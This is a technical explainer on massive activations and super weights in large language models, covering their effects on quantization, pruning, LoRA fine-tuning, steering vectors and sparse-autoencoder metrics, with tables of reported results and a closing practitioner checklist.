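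With the 500 included, the levels are 1.96 apart, so the four small values all become the same number. Without it, the levels are 0.003 apart.

How far the damage spreads depends on which numbers share a quantization grid. If all the tokens in a text share one grid, they all lose precision. Many methods give each token its own grid, which limits the damage to the spike tokens. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) found this pattern at the down-projections of layers 1 and 30, where massive values caused large rounding errors in only a few tokens. Those are the layers, counting from zero, where Llama-2-7B adds and cancels its spike.

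Yu and colleagues' remedy, in the last row of the table, replaces the massive activation with the median, rounds everything, and then restores the original value in 16 bits. They compared this with SmoothQuant, a widely used method that shrinks large activation channels and enlarges the matching weights to compensate. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, and the last column is the share of the rounding loss that their remedy recovers.

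| Model | 16 bits | Plain 8 bits | SmoothQuant | Hold out and restore | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 5.68 | 5.83 | 5.71 | 5.74 | 60% |
| Llama-13B | 5.09 | 5.20 | 5.13 | 5.15 | 45% |
| Llama-30B | 4.10 | 4.32 | 4.20 | 4.22 | 45% |
| OLMo-1B | 10.12 | 10.79 | – | 10.23 | 84% |
| OLMo-7B | 7.51 | 8.70 | – | 7.80 | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 5.32 | – | 5.31 | 14% |

Handling one number per tensor needs no sample data and gives 71 to 83 percent of SmoothQuant's improvement on the Llama models. SmoothQuant doesn't work on OLMo, because it relies on learned scale factors that OLMo's normalisation lacks. Handling the one number helps less on Mistral-7B. Yu and colleagues suspect that this model's normalisation already shrinks the massive activation, but plain rounding also worsened its score by only 0.07, so there was little to recover.

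The usual defence against large weights is to round weights in blocks of 64 or 128, so that a large weight makes rounding less precise only in its own block. Storing a scale for each block takes up space. Yu and colleagues clip the outlying weights, round to 4 bits and then restore the super weight in 16 bits. With this method, accuracy fell more slowly as they made the blocks larger. They call their approach data-free, but this version uses 500 text samples to choose the clipping threshold. They also found that two established methods protect the super weight without searching for it. AWQ scales it up by a factor of 12 in Llama-7B, and SqueezeLLM keeps the top 0.05 percent of outlying weights in 16 bits, which always includes the super weight.

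Current work aims to use 4 bits for weights, activations and stored keys and values together. With only 16 levels, most methods first rotate the activations, which spreads a large value over many channels. The next weight matrix undoes the rotation, so the model still computes the same thing. Wang, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *OffQ*, add a step that exploits the fixed direction of the spike. From each sample text they take the token with the largest single value, find the direction that these tokens share, and rotate it into one channel. A second rotation spreads that channel evenly over the others. With four channels and invented numbers, it does this:

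$$(60,\;1,\;-1,\;2)\;\to\;(31,\;28,\;30,\;31)$$

The large value is now an offset of 30 that all four channels share. The grid can start at 28, and its 4-bit step shrinks from about 4 to 0.2. Wang and colleagues report better perplexity and accuracy than earlier 4-bit methods across several model families.

The input of the down-projection, which contains the super neuron's own activation, is the hardest part to quantize. The layer multiplies the gate and up projections' outputs entry by entry, so a rotation of this input cannot be folded into the earlier weight matrices. Wang and colleagues identify the largest hidden neurons by their maximum activation and apply the rotation while the model runs, which adds some running time. *OSC* (2026) uses 8-bit numbers for these inputs in an otherwise 4-bit scheme.

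Another option is to quantize the first token less or not at all. *STaMP* (2025) keeps the first 64 tokens in 8 bits, which raises the average only to 4.125 bits. IntactKV stores the keys and values of the first few tokens without loss, and *G$^2$PTQ* (2026) describes it as free of overhead. *OScaR* (2026) argues that protecting selected tokens this way mixes precisions, which hardware handles poorly. Models trained with gated attention largely avoid the problem.

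### Pruning

Pruning removes the weights or neurons that score lowest on some measure of importance. The method Wanda, from *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), scores each weight by

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert$$

where $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ at every token of some sample texts. In the down-projection, input $j$ is the activation of hidden neuron $j$. Take a text of 2,048 tokens in which a super neuron has an activation of 500 at the first token and 0.05 at the others. Its $\lVert X_j\rVert$ is 500, whereas a neuron that stays at 0.05 throughout has 2.3. A weight of the same size therefore scores about 220 times higher if it belongs to the super neuron. Wanda compares only weights that write to the same output, so the super weight is safe.

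This protection comes entirely from the first token. Leaving that token out of the sample statistics, which is sensible in other kinds of analysis, makes the super neuron's activations look as small as those of its neighbours.

It is harder to predict whether a score based on variance will keep a super neuron, because that depends on how the variance is calculated. *SEAP* (2025) contrasts Wanda's score with one in the style of FLAP, a pruning method that favours neurons whose activations vary a lot. A super neuron's activation varies enormously across all the tokens of a text. But its activation at the first token is the same in every prompt that begins with BOS, so its variance there is zero and the neuron looks useless.

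*Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reduces the influence of sink tokens on Wanda's score by multiplying their activations by $1-s$, where $s$ measures how much of a sink the token is. The method is meant for models that fill in a text over several passes. In a model like Llama, an $s$ of 0.99 would reduce the activation of 500 to 5 and the super neuron's advantage from 220-fold to about 2.4-fold.

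*Supernodes and Halos* (2026) provides the best evidence that the choice of score matters. It removed half the hidden neurons from the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.1-8B using several scores, including Wanda, FLAP and weight size. Perplexity collapsed more severely when more of the most loss-critical neurons were removed. The paper's own method protects those neurons from removal and ranks only the others. They are a broader group than super neurons, so this evidence is indirect, but the same protection is easy to apply to a handful of super neurons whose indices are known.

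Attention heads that mostly attend to BOS are better candidates for removal than the neurons that create the sink. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) used such heads to guide pruning in three Gemma-3 models and got the lowest perplexity in ten of twelve settings, counting one tie. Even with this method, removing a sixteenth of Gemma-3-27B raised perplexity from 7.45 to 9.26, and removing a quarter raised it to 22.41.

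Damage to very few weights can disable a model, so any pruned model is worth checking against the original. This can be done by running the same short text with BOS through both and comparing the largest values in the residual stream just after the spike FFN. These values should be at the same token, in the same channels and of similar size. Multiple-choice benchmarks alone can mislead, because picking the most likely of four answers is much easier than writing text. When Subramanian and colleagues removed two super weights from OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on ARC-Easy fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent.

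### Fine-tuning

Most people fine-tune large models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank correction to some of the matrices. Oh and colleagues propose an addition called MacDrop, short for massive weights curriculum dropout. It makes the correction less dependent on super neurons by damaging them during training:

1. Before training, find the five neurons with the largest activations in the spike FFN at BOS.
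2. At step $t$ of $T$, set each weight in their gate and up vectors to zero with probability $p=0.8\,(1-t/T)$.
3. Update the correction, then restore the original weights.

The masking probability falls from 80 percent to zero, so by the end the correction is training alongside the intact model. The early damage is severe because the same random mask applies to the gate and up vectors. If a neuron's input is spread over many channels, both readings fall to about a fifth of their original values, and the activation falls to about a twenty-fifth.

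On Llama-3-8B with LoRA, mean accuracy on five tasks rose from 76.0 to 76.5. That gain is hard to distinguish from luck, because Oh and colleagues tried 24 schedules, with scores from 75.5 to 76.5, and this was the best. LongBench tests the use of long texts, and DoRA is a variant of LoRA that handles the size and direction of the weights separately.

| | LongBench, without → with MacDrop | Accuracy with three super neurons zeroed, without → with MacDrop |
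|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, LoRA | 39.03 → 40.54 | 40.4 → 47.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, DoRA | 39.07 → 39.48 | 40.3 → 72.7 |
| Mistral-7B, LoRA | 36.91 → 38.03 | 55.9 → 67.2 |
| Mistral-7B, DoRA | 36.77 → 36.93 | 56.4 → 73.3 |

The LongBench gains are uneven. With LoRA on Llama-3-8B, the score on one question-answering task rose by almost 12 points, while the score on another task fell by 6.5. The robustness gain with DoRA is far too large to be chance. After only 579 training steps, Llama-3-8B still scored 72.7 without three neurons it had previously depended on. The correction may have rebuilt the spike or made it unnecessary, and a plot of the residual stream would show which. Oh and colleagues warn that MacDrop may not help models such as Gemma-2, which are barely affected by losing these neurons.

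MacDrop never changes the super neurons' weights. Subramanian and colleagues instead trained only what they call super weights and froze everything else. Random guessing on ARC-Easy gives about 25 percent accuracy.

| Part of OLMo-1B that they trained | Trained parameters | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.65% |
| Top 100 "super weights" | 100 | 25.30% |
| Top 4,096 "super weights" | 4,096 | 26.30% |
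| The same 4,096 and their neighbours | about 36,864 | 25.59% |
| Random weights in the down-projections | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| LoRA on the attention matrices | 2.1 million | 66.88% |
| LoRA on the down-projections | 1.31 million | 68.77% |

OLMo-7B also fell from 73.3 percent to about 26. The random weights are the important control because they show that training a few thousand scattered weights isn't harmful in itself, though Subramanian and colleagues ran this control only once.

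They attribute the collapse to a lack of coordination, because each weight changes while the rest of its row and column stays fixed. Large activations may be enough to explain it. AdamW, the optimiser they used, changes all weights by roughly similar amounts, but the effect on the output is proportional to the neuron's activation. Changing a weight by 0.02 alters the output by 0.001 if the activation is 0.05, but by 10 if it is 500.

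It is unclear how many of the trained weights were super weights. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how they were chosen, and Yu and colleagues list only two for OLMo-1B, so at least 98 of the 100 weights in the smallest run must have come from elsewhere. Training the two listed weights alone, and then the other 98, would show which of them cause the collapse. Until that is tested, the practical advice is to train other parameters instead.

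*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* proposes a milder intervention called WeMask, which edits the input to the attention blocks that follow the spike FFN. It zeroes the spike token's channels with the largest learned RMSNorm factors, to make that token's nearly constant vector less rigid. On a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, masking 10 percent of the channels raised the mean score on five benchmarks from 64.43 to 64.91 without further training, and to 64.92 when the mask was also active during fine-tuning. Masking every channel without retraining lowered the mean to 37.89.

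Accuracy depends heavily on which channels are masked. On PIQA, it was 80.30 without a mask and 81.03 with WeMask, but only 56.02 with a mask on random channels and 49.24 with a mask on the channels with the largest activations. Another possible explanation for WeMask's results is that it leaves the massive activations alone, while the other masks remove them. This assumes that Qwen3-4B resembles Llama-2-7B, where measurements by Li and colleagues imply a very small RMSNorm factor for the main spike channel.

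On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, WeMask lowered all five scores slightly without retraining, and with retraining it raised three and lowered two. These results don't support the paper's claim that the improvement is consistent. The gains on Qwen3-4B are also small enough that the variation between fine-tuning runs could be larger.

### Similarity, averages and probes

Massive activations distort many of the statistics that researchers use to study a model, and cosine similarity is the simplest example. If two first-token vectors from Llama-2-7B share spikes of 2,557 and −1,507 but have unrelated values of about 0.3 in all other channels, their cosine similarity is above 0.9999. Without the two spike channels, it is about zero. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that one to five channels explained most of the variation in similarity in the models it studied, and that removing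 a single channel often changed which tokens looked alike. It recommends standardising every channel before computing similarity, by subtracting the channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

Averaging a model's internal vectors over a text carries a less obvious risk. The larger spike adds 256 to its channel of the average vector in a text of 10 tokens, but only 128 in a text of 20. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on such vectors, could use that channel to estimate text length and so appear to detect any property that correlates with length.

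The same thing can ruin a steering vector, which researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. They often compute it by subtracting the average vector for one set of texts from the average for another. If the texts in one set have 10 tokens and those in the other have 20, the difference contains 128 and −75 in the spike channels. Its length is then at least 148, while an ordinary token's vector has a length of about 19. If researchers added it to every token, the spike values would outweigh the change they intended.

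Many studies therefore exclude the first token from their statistics. This loses little information, because the token's vector is the same in every text that begins with BOS. The token should still stay in the input, since later tokens attend to it.

Excluding one position isn't always enough. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance in a middle layer lies along a single direction, the first principal component. Dropping the first position reduced that share from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen2.5-7B it was still 99.7 percent. A model can also have a large outlier that hardly affects the token under study. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) found that channel 788 of Llama-3.1 held 32 percent of the variance in the residual stream, but had little effect at the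 token where the model decides on its answer. The statistics therefore need checking at the positions a study uses.

### Sparse autoencoders

The best-documented distortion concerns sparse autoencoders. Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by the fraction of variance it leaves unexplained (FVU) when it rebuilds a model's activations from its features. Delisle and Tan split this score into two parts:

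$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}=w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}+(1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $w_1$ is the first principal component's share of the variance. The autoencoder reconstructs that component almost perfectly, so the first term is nearly zero. If $w_1$ is close to one, the second term is also tiny, however badly the autoencoder reconstructs the other components. On Qwen2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33.0 percent of the variance outside the first component unexplained, which makes the reported error about 890 times too small.

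The autoencoder features that look most important are also the least likely to reappear when the autoencoder is retrained. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one, then trained the autoencoder again from a different random start. In the most affected models, about 47 of the top 50 features had no match in the second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. This happens because an autoencoder can build one dominant direction out of many partly aligned features whose other components cancel, and each run produces a different combination. Removing one feature breaks the cancellation and raises the loss sharply, so the feature looks important.

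Their solution is to remove the first principal component before training the autoencoder and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recur from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. For an existing autoencoder, it is enough to exclude from the ranking any feature whose squared cosine similarity with that component is at least 0.01.

This also matters for steering. Delisle and Tan chose features from the top 50 and edited them to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". The edits never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen2.5-7B with the original ranking, but with the corrected ranking they succeeded in 9.0, 31.9 and 4.2 percent of cases, respectively. The correction changed the average accuracy of probes for sentiment, topic and emotion by less than one point in every model. The original ranking therefore does the most damage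 when researchers select features by their effect on the model.

A long vector can also score highly on a feature it barely resembles, because a standard autoencoder multiplies the vector's length by its cosine similarity with the feature (*Size Doesn't Matter*, 2026). A first token of length 2,968 and a similarity of 0.01 scores 30, while an ordinary token of length 19 and a similarity of 0.9 scores 17. The paper's alternative uses only the cosine and does better on probing. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found a family of features that fire on BOS, some orders of magnitude more strongly than on normal text. A coffee feature fired about as strongly on BOS as on text about coffee. Turning such a feature up at every position also changes the first token, with effects that are hard to predict.

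### A short checklist

- Before changing or analysing a model, record the spike FFN, the indices of the super neurons, the spike channels and tokens, and the size of the spike. Note whether the input began with BOS and whether layer numbers start at zero.
- Leave the super neurons' gate, up and down vectors out of pruning and direct training. Keep the super weight and the massive activation in 16 bits, or use a quantisation method designed for such outliers. Keep the first token in the input, but leave spike tokens out of averages, similarities and autoencoder scores.
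- Afterwards, run the recorded input again and compare the spike. Then measure perplexity, test at least one task that requires long written answers, and repeat any analysis with the spike channels standardised or removed.
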